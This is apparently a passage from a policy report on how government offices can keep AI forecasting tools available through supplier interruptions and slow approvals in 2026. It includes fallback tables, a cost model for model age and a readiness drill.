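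The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored its own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. An official with 21 days to advise a minister could have been without the model for 19 of them.

Whether the official's system could have coped depends on what else was ready. Other interruptions in 2026 would have required different fallbacks:

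| Interruption | What users lost | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic, June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An older Claude model, such as Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request | OpenAI's newest model, for everyone else | An older OpenAI model, such as GPT-5.5 |
| Defence department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products, early 2026 | Every Claude model on national security systems | Another supplier |

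The June case was the easiest to handle, because Anthropic's other models kept working and a team with a gateway could have switched to one by changing a single setting. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model was restricted at about the same time, so a plan to switch to a rival's newest model might have failed. The best fallback is an older model that the team has already tested with its own documents.

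The defence department's order was a harder test because it covered everything Anthropic made. It followed a dispute about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which also stopped a plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil. In August, about six months after the department's actions began, a federal judge ruled that they were "illegal and baseless". An office can't wait that long for a ruling, so it needs a second supplier under contract.

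Contracts can prevent some interruptions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or change it materially without government approval. That might protect an American agency from a supplier, but it wouldn't protect a British ministry from an order by the American government, and foreign users were the stated target in June. The administration's later rules for advanced models, which it hasn't published, may bring similar risks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ministry outside the United States should therefore keep at least one open model on its own computers, even though the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

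A restored model may behave differently. Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety filter that blocks more harmless requests than before, particularly in coding, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies the user when this happens, but an automated system could easily record the answer under Fable 5's name, so the log should store which model answered.

### Approving a model that is already old

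Slow approval can harm an office as much as losing a supplier. The defence department announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, and OpenAI later expected it to join in early July. It joined on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

A former official told Nextgov that the process is "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, keep track of users' security conditions, assemble data and anticipate what people will ask. One agency builds the secure environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The January strategy sets a target of 30 days from a model's public release to its deployment. 203 days is almost seven times that, though the comparison is a little unfair because adding a new supplier is harder than upgrading an existing one.

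Suppose an office clears one version at a time, each clearance takes *L* days, and a new model comes out just as each clearance starts. A version is *L* days old when it goes into use and 2*L* days old when the next one replaces it, so its average age is 1.5*L*. If plain forecasting bots improve by 0.9 points a month, as they did on Metaculus, the cost is:

| Time to clear a version | Average age in use | Points lost per question |
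|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 45 days | 1.4 |
| 203 days | 305 days | 9 |

Nine points is near the top of the range of 5 to 11 points that the best scaffolds added, so an office with slow clearances could lose more from delay than it gains from a good scaffold.

The office can save time by approving the secure environment once and deciding in advance which tests a new version must pass. The White House memorandum takes a step toward this by giving agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing the most advanced models and to change their procurement so that they can quickly add these models from several suppliers. Its rule against unapproved changes still requires a decision about every upgrade. This is reasonable because an unannounced change would make the log unreliable, but one named person should be able to make the decision in a day.

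### A readiness drill

An office can measure its readiness by counting the days from a model's release to its first scored advice on a real decision. These figures are illustrative:

| Stage | Unprepared office (days) | Prepared office (days) | What the prepared office already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 40 | 0 | Terms that cover new versions from several suppliers |
| Hosting and security tests | 120 | 14 | An approved environment and standard tests |
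| Connection to data | 30 | 1 | Connectors and a gateway |
| Accuracy tests | 60 | 3 | Resolved questions and stored research |
| Approval | 14 | 1 | A named person and a written pass mark |
| First request, with review and delivery | 5 | 3 | A briefing template and an available reviewer |
| **Release to first advice** | **269** | **22** | |
| Wait for an outcome | 30 | 30 | A question that resolves within a month |
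| **Release to first score** | **299** | **52** | |

Preparation saves 247 days, nearly half of them in hosting and security. The prepared office spends more than half of the time before its first score waiting for an outcome. The team should therefore attach to each decision at least one question that resolves early. For the inspection bill, the team could ask whether a committee will publish its report by the end of February, which would provide a score long before parliament votes.

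A team can practise before a new model is released by choosing a model the office has never used, pretending it came out that morning, and taking it through every stage. The team should record working time and waiting time separately for each stage. If approval takes 14 days but only two hours of work, hiring more engineers won't speed it up.

The drill should include losing a supplier. On an unannounced day, a manager switches off the main model while a request is in progress. The office passes if it delivers the briefing on time, the replacement model appears in the log, and nobody has to rebuild a connector. The team should then run several recent requests on both models and, if the probabilities are very different, examine the fallback more closely before relying on it.

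Even the prepared office would finish on day 22, a day too late for an official who has three weeks. American agencies may be able to start sooner. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, asks companies to voluntarily give the federal government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. That access is for assessing the model's capabilities and risks, but if the evaluators shared their security results, a policy office could save most of the 14 days.

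Other offices should start work on the request with the model they already have, and add the new one if it passes in time. On 12 June, an office following the 22-day schedule would have been on its third day of security tests with Fable 5, and its official would still have been getting advice from the old model.
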